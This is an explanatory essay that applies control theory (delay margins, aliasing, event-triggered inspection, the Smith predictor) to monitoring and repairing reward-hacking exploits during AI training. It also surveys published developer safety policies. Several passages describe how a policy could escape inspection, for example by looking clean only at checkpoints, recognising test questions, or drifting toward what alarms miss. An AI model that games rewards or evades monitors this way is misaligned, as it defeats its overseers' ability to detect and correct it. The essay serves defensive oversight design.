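Controllers that change their rule over time can tolerate delays beyond the 2/p bound, even when the delay is unknown. Middleton and Miller cite earlier proofs that a linear controller whose rule varies periodically can achieve any delay margin, and Ringh and colleagues report methods that work for any delay bound chosen in advance. Such a controller might make a correction, wait until the effect must have arrived, and use what it observes to choose the next correction, though the error still grows during the wait.

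*Fixed-time stabilization of systems with nilpotent matrices* (2026) gives a smoothly varying controller for large unknown delays, mainly for plants whose poles are all at zero. The 2/p bound doesn't apply to those plants, and the controller's guarantee is weaker for plants that depart from this form. *Robust Data-Driven Output Feedback for Systems With Unknown Input Delays* (2026) uses recorded data and a known range of possible delays. It seeks one controller that stabilizes every combination of plant and delay consistent with the data, so the controller doesn't need to identify the true delay first.

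People who repair a proxy can try something, wait, and change their approach, so they aren't LTI controllers, and the 2/p bound isn't a strict limit on them. But the error still grows by a factor of e^(aτ) during a delay of τ.

### What feedback costs on an unstable plant

Stability is a low standard, since a stable loop may still amplify disturbances badly. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, a published version of a lecture he gave in 1989, uses a result by Hendrik Bode to show how much amplification is unavoidable. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance with frequency ω. Feedback helps where S is below 1 and does harm where S is above 1. Bode's integral, taken over all frequencies, is

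∫ ln S(ω) dω = π · (sum of the growth rates of the unstable parts)

For a stable plant with a stable controller, the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies comes with an equal deterioration at others (measured by the logarithm). For an unstable plant, the deterioration is always larger than the improvement. Stein calls the quantity in the integral "dirt" and compares the control designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

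In theory, a designer could spread the dirt in a thin layer over an endless range of high frequencies. As *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) points out, this takes an excessive bandwidth and is rarely practical. Real loops respond predictably only up to some frequency Ω, which Stein calls the *available bandwidth*, and the dirt has to fit below it. If the controller spreads it evenly, then Ω·ln S = πp, and the lowest achievable peak is

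S = e^(πp/Ω)

Stein puts the available bandwidth of a person balancing a stick at about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. The formula gives a peak of 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre one. With a peak of 12, an error of about 8% in the loop's response can make the stick fall.

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some conditions, without automatic control, an error in its pitch would have grown at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. He estimated the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second. After allowing for the performance the aircraft needed, he found that S had to reach at least about 1.75 and that the phase margin could be at most about 35 degrees, while the military specification required 45. Several design teams argued over who was making a mistake before they agreed that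 the limit was unavoidable, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption.

Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked this analysis using detailed models of the aircraft. He confirmed the figure of 40 but traced it to the interaction between the actuators and the control law, whereas Stein had attributed it to airframe bending and computer speed. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller and is hard to know in advance. When Grauer applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, an estimate based on its hardware was too optimistic. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

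Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. A dead time τ adds 57 degrees of phase lag at a frequency of 1/τ, so 1/τ is a reasonable guess at the available bandwidth. The rule then becomes aτ ≤ 0.1, a tenth of the limit for a fixed gain. This is only a rough guide, but it agrees with the table above, where the range of workable gains is wide at aτ = 0.1 and narrow near 1.

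### One bit per doubling

Feedback must also carry enough information. Suppose a controller knows only that the error lies within a certain interval. Each time the error doubles, so does the width of the interval. One bit of feedback, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can at best halve that width. The controller therefore needs at least one bit per doubling to keep its uncertainty from growing.

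The *data-rate theorem* generalizes this. If the independent unstable parts of a linear plant multiply by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on at each step, the required number of bits per step is

R > log₂|λ₁| + log₂|λ₂| + …

The classical theorem assumes that the sensor measures the plant perfectly and that only the channel to the controller is limited. In *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead consider a limited sensor. They prove that its measurements must supply information about the plant's unstable parts at least as fast as those parts expand. Later processing cannot recover information that the sensor failed to capture. Some kinds of uncertainty require a margin above the minimum rate.

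For an exploit that doubles every 50 updates, the minimum is only 0.02 bits per update, and a team that labels a hundred outputs collects far more than that. But only information about the exploit counts toward this minimum. If raters are fooled into giving the same labels whether or not the policy uses the exploit, the labels carry no information about it, however many the team collects. The minimums for independent exploits also add together, so a thousand exploits growing at this rate would need 20 bits per update.

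A team can't relax its monitoring just because the exploit has become rare. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that stabilizing an unstable process requires a channel as good as the one needed to report on the process when nobody controls it. Uncertainty about the process raises this requirement, according to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014).

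Delay does not appear in the formula. Late information can still keep the error bounded, though the bound is larger. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that the same formula holds for keeping a nonlinear plant at a chosen point, using the plant's growth rates near that point, but that control from any starting state is a fundamentally different problem.

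### An exploit that doubles every 50 updates

As an invented example, suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of a policy's outputs and its share doubles every 50 updates. Its growth rate is a = 0.693/50 = 0.0139 per update. A fixed gain can hold the exploit down only if the correction delay is below 1/a, about 72 updates. No LTI controller can have a delay margin above 2/a, about 144 updates. Stein's rule of thumb, in the rough translation above, would limit the delay to about 7 updates.

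With a delay of 36 updates, the correction at each update must remove between 1.4% and 3.5% of the measured share. A weaker correction lets the exploit spread, and a stronger one produces growing swings. A team that knows its delay is 200 updates could still use prediction in principle, but the share would grow 16-fold before the first correction took effect.

A share of outputs can't double forever. Suppose it levels off at 80%, following the usual S-shaped curve

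ds/dt = a·s·(1 − s/80)

where s is the share in percent. Near zero this is the exponential growth assumed so far. At higher shares, a small deviation grows at the rate a·(1 − s/40), which is half as fast at 20% and zero at 40%. The two limits therefore apply to keeping the exploit rare. A team content to hold it at 20% could take twice the delay, 144 updates with a fixed gain, but that is a lot of exploitation to accept. Above 40%, deviations shrink by themselves, and without correction the policy settles at 80%.

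Levelling off also makes recovery easier. Stein points out that a controller of limited strength can stabilize an unstable plant only from small errors, because a large enough error grows faster than the strongest possible correction. On the S-shaped curve, however, growth peaks at 0.28 percentage points per update, when the share is 40%. A sustained correction that can remove more than this per update will bring the share down from any level, even if it starts very late.

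The share of outputs containing the exploit also cannot fall below zero, so its swings would not look like the sine waves of the linear model. If the team withdraws its correction once the exploit seems to be gone, but one output in 10,000 still contains it, the share takes about 500 updates to climb back to 10%. The exploit would therefore return in outbreaks separated by long quiet periods.

The equation also assumes that the correction shrinks with the measured error. This may be true of a penalty that a program keeps adjusting to the measured share. But a repair to the reward model remains in place as the error shrinks, and if it makes the exploit earn less reward than the alternatives, the growth rate a becomes negative. The exploit then dies out without further correction, and neither the 72-update nor the 144-update limit applies. The delay still determines how far the exploit spreads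 before the repair arrives.

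## Checking at intervals: sampling, aliasing and event-triggered inspection

A bather feels the water continuously, but people inspect a training run only at intervals. The interval between inspections adds to the correction delay. A quantity that swings between inspections may also look steady, or seem to swing at a very different rate.

### Half an interval of extra delay

Computers also control machines by periodic inspection. In *sampled-data control*, as Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén describe it in *Computer Control*, a sensor measures the plant every T seconds, a program computes a correction, and a *hold* keeps that correction in force until the next one arrives. Between measurements, the information behind the correction ages from zero to T seconds. Its average age is T/2, so for slow changes the loop behaves as if it had a dead time of T/2 on top of the time needed to process the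 measurement and act on it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Digital Control Basics* (2010) gives the total delay for a computer as T/2 if it issues the correction almost at once, and up to 3T/2 if it waits until the end of the interval.

The invented exploit from the last section doubles every 50 updates, and a fixed gain can stabilize it only if the delay is below about 72 updates. Suppose a team inspects the policy every 60 updates and a repair takes another 30 to have an effect. The total delay is about 60 updates, half the inspection interval plus the repair time, and the gain must be between a and 1.3a, where a is the exploit's growth rate. If the team inspects every 20 updates instead, the delay falls to about 40 and the upper limit on the gain rises to about 2.2a.

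The half-interval rule sets the stability limit too high when the interval is long and processing is quick. Suppose a shower has no pipe delay, and the bather feels the water only every T seconds and turns the tap at a constant rate in between. The rule gives a limit of 3.14 on kT, but the true limit is 2, as it is for any loop that corrects in steps using current information.

A long interval also needs a different controller. Wittenmark and colleagues simulate the arm of a disk drive under a controller designed for continuous measurement. With a measurement every 0.3 time units, the arm moves almost as well as it does under continuous measurement, but at 1.4 time units the loop is unstable. A controller designed for the 1.4-unit interval brings the arm to its target in two measurements. A team that can inspect only rarely should likewise choose its corrections for that interval, rather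 than use a gain suited to continuous monitoring.

### Cycles that are not there

Under Claude Shannon's sampling theorem of 1949, measurements capture a signal completely only if the sampling frequency is more than twice the signal's highest frequency. Half the sampling frequency is called the *Nyquist frequency*, and measurements cannot correctly show changes at higher frequencies. To follow a cycle of 100 updates, a team has to inspect more often than every 50 updates.

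A cycle too fast for the measurements can appear as a slower one, which is called *aliasing*. In an example from Wittenmark and colleagues, one wave completes 0.1 cycles per second and another 0.9. Measured once a second, they give identical readings.

Suppose the share of outputs containing an exploit swings between 1% and 9% every 100 updates. A team that inspects every 100 updates always catches the cycle at the same point, so it gets the same reading each time. That reading may be 1%, 9% or anything between, depending on when the team started. If it inspects every 90 updates, it gets these readings:

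| Update | 0 | 90 | 180 | 270 | 360 | 450 | 540 | 630 | 720 | 810 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (%) | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 5.0 |

The share seems to cycle every 900 updates because the apparent frequency is the difference between the true frequency and the nearest multiple of the sampling frequency, here 1/90 − 1/100 = 1/900.

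A team that made a repair at update 0 would probably credit it with the fall over the next 200 updates, and then conclude that the repair was wearing off. The false cycle would also mislead a team that estimates its correction delay as about a quarter of the period. A period of 900 updates would give an estimated delay of about 225 updates, while the true period of 100 would give 25. An easy test is to change the inspection interval. With inspections every 80 updates, the apparent period drops to 400, while a real 900-update cycle would stay at 900.

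A team that corrects only at inspections can't produce such a fast cycle by overcorrecting, because it needs at least one inspection for each change of direction. The cycle would have to come from something else, such as a program that adjusts a penalty at every update or training data that repeat in a fixed order.

Engineers prevent aliasing by filtering out fast components before sampling. The equivalent for a training run is to draw outputs from the whole interval instead of only from the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). Averaging over 90 updates shrinks the false cycle in the table to 11% of its height. But the outputs are then half an interval old on average when the team inspects them, so the filter adds delay. With the typical values that Wittenmark and colleagues use, the filter adds about 1.4 intervals of delay, almost three times as much as the hold. Their rule of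 thumb allows for both delays and gives 45 to 125 measurements per cycle at the crossover frequency.

Jury (1957), in *Hidden oscillations in sampled-data control systems*, showed that a plant with an oscillatory response of its own can swing between measurements without the swing appearing in them. The standard mathematical method describes the loop only at the moments of measurement, and it fails if the interval is half the period of the swing or longer. Something similar could happen in training for a simpler reason. If a program ran a short round of safety training just before saving each checkpoint, every checkpoint could look clean even if the exploit was common between checkpoints.

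### Inspecting at random times

Irregular timing helps against both false cycles and hidden ones, but Shapiro and Silverman found that aliasing generally persists when measurements only jitter around a fixed grid. For example, suppose the team plans an inspection every 100 updates and randomly shifts each one by up to 10 updates. If the grid coincides with the low points of the 100-update cycle, every reading will still be between 1% and 1.8%.

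Choosing each gap between inspections independently solves this, because the timing then drifts through the whole cycle. *Poisson sampling* does this by making an inspection equally likely at every moment, whatever happened before. According to Adegbola (1971), it avoids aliasing even for signals with no highest frequency. The cycle then shows up as scatter in the readings, and their average approaches the true average of 5%.

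Random timing also helps when behaviour depends on the schedule, as with the safety training before each checkpoint. If an exploit is active during only a tenth of the updates, 22 inspections at random times have a 90% chance of catching it. A fixed schedule might never catch it. However, random timing doesn't help if the policy can distinguish inspections from its ordinary tasks by their content, for example because the test questions are unusual.

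Poisson sampling lengthens the average wait between the appearance of a new exploit and the next inspection. With an inspection every 100 updates, the wait averages 50 updates and never exceeds 100. With Poisson sampling at the same average rate, it averages 100 updates, and one wait in 20 exceeds 300. Antunes and Hespanha (2024) proved that even spacing gives the best average performance among schedules fixed in advance.

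Inspecting once at a random moment in each block of 100 updates is a reasonable compromise. The average wait for an inspection is then 58 updates, and the longest is just under 200. This weakens false cycles about as much as averaging over the block does. Unlike with Poisson sampling, however, anyone who knows the scheme can be sure after each inspection that there won't be another until the next block.

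### Acting only when the error is large

Under all these schedules, most inspections happen when little is wrong. *Event-triggered control* corrects the system only when the error crosses a threshold.

The classic comparison is Åström and Bernhardsson's *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (1999). The paper considers an integrator, a plant that adds up its inputs, under random disturbances. Without correction, the variance of its error (the average squared error) grows by a constant amount v per unit of time. Each correction immediately resets the error to zero.

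If the controller corrects every h units of time, the error's variance grows from 0 to vh between corrections and averages vh/2. If it instead corrects only when the error reaches +d or −d, the average time between corrections is d²/v. The error's probability density is then a triangle that peaks at zero and reaches zero at −d and +d, which has a variance of d²/6. The two controllers correct equally often on average when d² = vh. In that case, the variance under the threshold rule is vh/6, a third of the average variance under the periodic rule.

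Suppose the error typically wanders by one percentage point in 100 updates. Correcting it every 100 updates leaves a typical error of 0.71 points, while correcting it whenever it reaches one point leaves a typical error of 0.41 points.

Åström and Bernhardsson also compare the threshold rule with ordinary sample-and-hold control, where the ratio is 3 + √3, or about 4.7. Part of that advantage comes from the instantaneous resets, so three is the fairer figure for the effect of timing alone. The advantage is larger for unstable plants when corrections are rare. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* (2017) proves that for this kind of plant no other event-triggered rule with the same average rate does better without using future information. For more general plants, *Linear Quadratic Control With Event-Based Control Actions* (2026) gives rules that achieve a lower average cost than periodic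 control with a given period.

These results concern random disturbances, and the advantage disappears in the worst case. In *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ₂ gain of h∞ optimal periodic control*, Antunes and Hespanha (2023) measure a controller by the largest ratio of a disturbance's effect to its size. They prove, under mild conditions, that no event-triggered controller can improve on the best periodic one by this measure while also sending measurements less often for every disturbance. For any trigger rule, they can construct a disturbance that either does at least as much damage as under periodic control or forces at least as many transmissions. Chance drift in a policy's behaviour is more like the random case, but a policy that training pushes toward whatever the trigger misses is closer to the worst case.

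### Relative thresholds and minimum gaps

A fixed threshold keeps the error within bounds but does not bring it to zero. Tabuada (2007), in *Event-triggered real-time scheduling of stabilizing control tasks*, introduced a threshold that shrinks with the error. Let x be the current error and e the difference between the last measured error and the current one. The controller takes a new measurement when

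|e| ≥ σ·|x|

where σ is a constant that the designer chooses. In the shower without a pipe, the correction is based on the last measurement, so dx/dt = −k(x + e). As long as e is smaller than x, the correction has the right sign and the error keeps shrinking, so any σ below 1 is safe.

A trigger rule also has to guarantee a minimum time between events. Otherwise it could demand more and more corrections in less and less time, which no real controller could deliver. In the shower example, the guarantee follows from a short calculation. A time s after a measurement, the error has fallen by a fraction ks of its measured size. The trigger condition is therefore ks = σ(1 − ks), which gives

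s = σ / (k(1 + σ))

If σ = 0.5 and the bather corrects a tenth of the felt error per second, the gap between checks is 3.3 seconds, no matter how small the error becomes.

Dead time is another reason for a minimum gap. Suppose a repair takes 36 updates to have any effect, and a program tests the threshold at every update. Once the error crosses the threshold, it stays above it for at least another 36 updates. If the program ordered a new repair every time it found the error above the threshold, it would order about 36 before the first had any effect. After ordering a repair, the trigger should therefore either ignore that error until the repair has had time to work, or account for repairs that have not yet taken effect.

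Event-triggered control reduces the number of corrections but still requires constant measurement. *Self-triggered control* avoids this by using a model of the plant to calculate, at each measurement, when to take the next one. Anta and Tabuada developed such schedules for a class of nonlinear plants. The schedules guarantee stability and require far less computing than periodic control.

For the exploit that doubles every 50 updates, a team might want repairs to take effect before its share reaches 1%. At 0.1%, the exploit is 166 updates from 1%. If repairs take 36 updates, the next inspection can wait 130 updates. At 0.5%, it can wait only 14. But the calculation covers only the known exploit, and a new one could appear the next day and double every 10 updates.

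### Schedules and alarms for a training run

Exploits grow with training rather than calendar time, so weekly inspections, though easy to organise, can miss more growth when training speeds up. If a team adds computers and goes from 100 updates a week to 300, the growth of the example exploit between inspections rises from 4-fold to 64-fold. Inspecting after a set number of updates avoids this, but updates differ in size. A set amount of compute has a similar weakness, because it can change a policy a lot or hardly at all. It may be better to inspect whenever the policy has moved a set distance from the last inspected version. Aouad and colleagues use a distance of this kind, K, to predict when further optimization stops helping.

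An alarm can prompt an inspection before the next scheduled one. A sudden jump in reward could trigger it, because an exploit raises the proxy by definition. But real improvements also raise the reward, and an exploit that spreads slowly may never cause a jump. A more specific alarm compares the proxy with a *held-out measure*, a second judgement of quality that plays no part in training, and goes off when the proxy rises and the held-out measure doesn't. Gao and colleagues' gold score was such a measure.

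The threshold has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose an exploit normally appears in 1% of outputs, and each check covers 400 outputs, so about four contain it. An alarm set at eight (2%) will go off by chance in about one check in 20, and one set at 12 (3%) in about one in 1,000. If the exploit starts to double every 50 updates, the higher setting delays the alarm by 29 updates, which adds to the correction delay, as the inspection interval does.

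The main weakness of any alarm is that it responds only to what its sensor measures. If an exploit inflates both the proxy and the held-out measure, the alarm stays silent. Scheduled inspections have the same blind spot if they use the same measure, but people who inspect outputs directly may notice a problem that nobody thought to measure. It therefore makes sense to set a maximum interval between inspections as well as an alarm. In Antunes and Hespanha's model, the scheduler must send a measurement after a set number of steps even if nothing has triggered one.

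### What developers have published

AI developers publish policies with both schedules and triggers, though these mostly concern dangerous capabilities, not flawed rewards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next one. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a new assessment when a model's effective compute, which also counts gains in efficiency, had grown fourfold, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The policy used calendar time for these improvements because Anthropic had no better measure of their effect.

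Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released in February, added a regular schedule. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review* describes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering what the models can do, how they could cause harm and what the company does about it. According to the article, Anthropic had also found it increasingly hard to determine when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, which is a strong reason not to rely on threshold triggers alone.

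OpenAI combines scheduled and event-triggered review. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company will reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations raise the risk. With a six-month schedule alone, a new problem would go unreviewed for three months on average, so much depends on whether people notice the changes that are supposed to trigger a revision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a trigger before release, requiring safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

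Events of this kind led OpenAI to pause training in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The pause followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed during development. A trigger can reduce the number of interventions but does not remove the need for this extra computing, because it depends on continuous monitoring.

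## Compensating for a known delay with a model: the Smith predictor

More frequent inspection shortens the delay in a loop, but it can't remove the part that comes from the plant. A lower gain keeps the loop stable despite that remaining delay, but it slows the corrections. In 1957, O. J. M. Smith published another option, now called the *Smith predictor*, which runs a model of the plant alongside the real one to predict the effects of corrections already made. The review *Control of dead-time process* calls it the best-known and most widely used method of its kind. According to Ingimundarson (2003), in *Dead-Time Compensation and Performance Monitoring in Process Control*, the predictor gained much of its practical value only with computer control, because analog components could hardly reproduce a delay.

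### Counting the water already in the pipe

In the shower with the 20-second pipe, the water that reaches the bather now left the tap 20 seconds ago. The water leaving the tap now differs from it by exactly the corrections made since then. The bather can therefore calculate

predicted error = felt error + corrections made in the last 20 seconds

and turn the tap in proportion to the result. In the table, two bathers start with water 10 degrees too cold, and each corrects a tenth of the error per second. One uses the felt error and the other the predicted error.

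| Seconds | Felt error without prediction | Felt error with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 20 | −10 | −10 |
| 30 | 0 | −3.7 |
| 40 | 10 | −1.4 |
| 50 | 15 | −0.5 |
| 60 | 10 | −0.2 |
| 80 | −16.7 | 0.0 |

After 30 seconds the first bather seems to have done better, but water 15 degrees too hot is already leaving the tap.

Most plants do more than delay their input, so the controller needs a model. It then works in four steps:

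1. A model without the delay calculates the output that the corrections would produce if they took effect at once.
2. A copy of this output, held back by τ, gives the reading that the sensor should show now.
3. The controller subtracts that expected reading from the real one. The difference, or *mismatch*, comes from disturbances and from errors in the model.
4. The controller adds the mismatch to the output from step 1 and acts on the sum.

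If the model is perfect and nothing disturbs the plant, the mismatch is zero and the controller acts on the model's present output alone. The controller uses the late measurement only to correct the model.

### Why the delay leaves the equation

The derivation follows a signal of the form e^(st) around the loop. The signal grows if s is positive and decays if s is negative, and it also oscillates if s has an imaginary part. Let the controller multiply this signal by C and the plant, without its delay, multiply it by G. The delay multiplies it by e^(−sτ). Because the controller pushes against the error, one trip around an ordinary loop multiplies the signal by −C·G·e^(−sτ). The signal can persist only if this product is 1, so

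1 + C·G·e^(−sτ) = 0

Engineers call this the *characteristic equation*. The loop is stable if every solution s has a negative real part.

Let u be the controller's output. With the predictor, the signal that reaches the controller is

G·u + (G·e^(−sτ)·u − G·e^(−sτ)·u) = G·u

The first term in the brackets comes from the real plant and the second from the delayed copy of the model. They cancel if the model is perfect, and the characteristic equation becomes

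1 + C·G = 0

In the shower, the pipe only delays the water, so G = 1. A bather who turns the tap at a rate of k times the error has C = k/s. The ordinary equation is then s + k·e^(−sτ) = 0, which has growing solutions once kτ exceeds 1.57. The predictor's equation is s + k = 0, and its only solution, s = −k, is a steady decay at any gain.

The designer can therefore choose a controller as if there were no delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) does this with a neural network trained to control a simulated process without delay. Without the predictor, the network handled delays of up to about 20 seconds and did worse beyond that.

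The physical delay remains, so the output responds to a new target as it would in a loop without delay, but τ later. An unforeseen disturbance goes uncorrected for at least τ after the sensor detects it. If the disturbance enters at the same point as the corrections, it first takes τ to reach the sensor. Da Silva, Flesch and Normey-Rico (2020), in *Controlling industrial dead-time systems*, point out that even an ideal controller then takes two delays, one to detect the disturbance and one to counter it.

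### A process with a long dead time

MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* simulates a process typical of chemical plants, with a dead time of 93.9 seconds and a lag of 40.2 seconds. An ordinary proportional-integral (PI) controller with a proportional gain of 0.05 takes about 600 seconds to settle at a new target. Raising the gain increases the overshoot, and the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 0.14.

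With the predictor, a PI controller can use a gain of 0.57, four times that limit. The output doesn't change for 93.9 seconds, then approaches the target with a time constant of 12.5 seconds. This means the remaining error falls to 37% of its size every 12.5 seconds. The output comes within 2% of the target after about 143 seconds in total and doesn't overshoot.

MathWorks then changed the plant but not the model. It tested one plant with 11% lower gain and a dead time of 90 seconds, and another with 7% higher gain and a dead time of 100 seconds. Both controllers were sensitive to these changes. To make the predictor more robust, MathWorks slowed the filter through which the mismatch reaches the controller. The original filter had a lag of 20 seconds. The new one passes a tenth of any new mismatch at once and the rest with a lag of 100 seconds. Performance then varied less between plants,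 but the response was slightly slower when the model was right. In a similar comparison, *Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB* (2020) found that model errors made the predictor slightly worse, but it still outperformed PI control.

### When the assumed delay is wrong

If the true delay differs from the assumed one by δ, the measurement and the model's delayed output no longer cancel. They leave a remainder equal to the difference between the plant's output at two moments δ apart, and the controller treats it as an error. For an oscillation of angular frequency ω, the remainder's amplitude is 2·|sin(ωδ/2)| times that of the oscillation. This factor is close to zero for slow oscillations but reaches 2 when the period is 2δ. A low-gain controller hardly responds to oscillations that fast, but a high-gain controller does, and its corrections can keep them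 growing.

Wafi derives a guarantee for stable plants. If the model is otherwise exact and the loop without delay would settle with a time constant λ, the predictor is stable as long as the error in the delay is smaller than λ. For the bather, λ is 1/k, or 10 seconds. For a bather who reacts ten times as strongly, λ is only one second, so the guarantee applies only if they know the 20-second delay to within 5%.

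By the same calculation, the guarantee in MathWorks' example covers delay errors of up to 12.5 seconds without a filter, 32.5 seconds with the original filter, and about 107 seconds with the slower one.

Overestimating the delay can be as harmful as underestimating it, since the mismatch between the model's output and the real output is equally large either way. Grimholt and Skogestad's *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?* gives an example with a dead time of 1, a lag of 1 and λ = 0.3. The loop is unstable if the true delay is between 0.45 and 0.66 shorter than assumed, between 0.48 and 0.85 longer, or at least 1.38 longer, but it is stable in the gaps between these ranges. A loop with an ordinary PID controller becomes unstable only if the delay is longer than assumed.

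This does not show up in the usual safety margins. Grimholt and Skogestad cite a 1980 result by Palmor that a predictor with very high gain has good gain and phase margins but an arbitrarily small delay margin. The loop gain of such a predictor crosses one at several frequencies, and a crossover at a high frequency leaves very little delay margin.

### Plants whose errors do not fade

The original predictor has a further weakness if the plant's errors don't fade by themselves. Suppose the plant follows dx/dt = a·x plus the corrections, as in the earlier model of a growing exploit. The model receives the same corrections, so they cancel in the mismatch m between plant and model, which leaves

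dm/dt = a·m + disturbances

No correction can influence the mismatch m, which fades if a is negative, stays constant if a is zero, as in a plant that accumulates its inputs, and grows without limit if a is positive. Zaccarian and Nešić, in *A cascade interpretation of the Smith predictor and the arising enhanced scheme*, prove that the original predictor is robust to disturbances and small model errors if and only if the plant's own errors die out.

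A predictor can still stabilize a plant with a single integrator, as *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) notes, but a constant disturbance then leaves a permanent error. Wafi's network also kept an unstable plant on target in simulations with a predictor. But Wafi cautions that runs of limited length don't guarantee stability, and a small mismatch may not have had time to grow.

Hajdu and Insperger (2014), in *Demonstration of the sensitivity of the Smith predictor to parameter uncertainties*, studied a borderline case, an undamped plant that oscillates forever. Even the slightest overestimate of its stiffness can make the loop unstable, but a slight underestimate does not. With a little damping, the loop stays stable despite small errors in either direction, but the range of workable gains shrinks sharply as the overestimate rises from 10% to 12%.

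### Predictors for unstable plants and varying delays

Normey-Rico and Camacho's *filtered Smith predictor* passes the mismatch through a filter chosen for the plant. *Control of dead-time process* applies it to a plant whose errors grow at a rate of 1 per second, with a delay of 2 seconds. The growth rate times the delay is 2, twice the limit for a fixed gain. An error grows 7.4-fold during the delay, and the filter has to multiply a mismatch that grows at this rate by the same factor. In the simulation, a disturbance takes 2 seconds to reach the output. Its effect then grows uncorrected for another 2 seconds, and the loop needs about 7 more to remove most of it. Programmers have to cancel the growing term in the formulas before writing the program, because the program must not run the unstable model itself.

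*Finite spectrum assignment* forecasts one delay ahead from each late measurement, using the corrections made during that delay. This is the prediction formula from the discussion of unstable plants. Because each new measurement replaces the starting point, an error in the model can build up over only one delay. Krstic's *Lyapunov Tools for Predictor Feedbacks for Delay Systems* analyses a version with a low-pass filter for plants that may be unstable and have arbitrarily long delays, and examines its robustness to errors in the delay. Zaccarian and Nešić instead feed the mismatch back into the model, which continually pulls the model toward the plant.

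The Smith predictor is meant for constant delays and may do worse if they vary a lot, according to *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems*, which therefore bases its estimate on the longest possible delay. *From classical to Networked Control* (2020) adapts the filtered Smith predictor to delays that vary within known bounds. Adjusting one setting of the filter to reject disturbances better makes the controller less robust to model errors.

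### Do simpler controllers do as well?

Grimholt and Skogestad recommend against using the Smith predictor. They call it a myth that PI and PID controllers are sluggish when delays are long and that a predictor does much better. They tuned PI, PID and predictor loops to be equally robust, not counting robustness to errors in the delay, and measured the total error after disturbances. The table shows the improvement over PI control at one typical level of robustness.

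| Lag divided by dead time | Smith predictor | PID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure delay) | 11% | None |
| 1 | 23% | 27% |
| 8 | 17% | 33% |
| 20 | −8% | 35% |

The Smith predictor has an advantage only when the process is a pure delay, where derivative action is useless, and only if the designer knows the delay well.

Da Silva and colleagues reach a less sweeping conclusion, that the choice between a PID controller and a filtered predictor depends more on the quality of the model than on the length of the delay. In one simulation with a rough model and cautious tuning, the two performed almost equally, with the PID controller scoring 21.1 and the predictor 20.2 on a performance index where lower is better. With an exact model and faster tuning, the predictor scored 11.8 and the PID controller 18.7, but the predictor's delay margin was only 0.52 seconds, compared with 3.87 seconds for PID. For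 unstable plants, however, the filtered predictor had both better performance and a larger delay margin.

They also tested a real electric shower with a dead time of 8 seconds and a lag of 13.7 seconds. A PID controller scored 108.2, where lower is better. A model predictive controller, which uses a model to plan several corrections ahead, scored 114.9 with cautious tuning and 107.3 with faster tuning. The faster tuning had a delay margin of about 2 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for PID.

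The predictor's complexity is another disadvantage. Ingimundarson points out that a predictor with a PI controller and a simple model has five parameters, while a PID controller has three and people can tune it by hand. Engineers in industry still dispute which is better. Emerson Automation Experts' *Deadtime Compensated PID versus Smith Predictor Control* (2025) reports a comparison in which a PID controller with a delay in its integral term outperformed the predictor. Emerson sells controllers with a similar feature, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

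### What a training team could forecast

To use a predictor, a team repairing a reward proxy would need a record of the repairs that have not yet taken effect, a forecast of what those repairs will do, and a forecast of what the policy will be when the next repair takes effect.

The record is easy to keep because each repair changes data, code or a reward model, and the team can log the update at which it made the change. But people who manage delayed systems often ignore corrections they have already ordered, so the team may keep the record and not use it.

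A team can forecast the effect of a repair only roughly. It could look at how far and how fast similar exploits declined after earlier repairs, or try the repair on a smaller model first. Wafi shows how to estimate a delay from such a record by adjusting the assumed delay until the model's output fits the data. The method needs an accurate model and a record with enough variation to tell one delay from another, and a team with only two or three past repairs doesn't have either of these. Wafi also warns that a successful estimate doesn't prove that a predictor would be stable if it kept updating its estimate while controlling the system.

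Forecasting the policy is the hardest part. The team can extrapolate the growth of a known exploit, and some training methods look a single update ahead. Nobody can extrapolate an exploit that the policy hasn't found yet. A team with spare computing capacity could train a copy of the policy ahead of the main run, but the copy may find different exploits.

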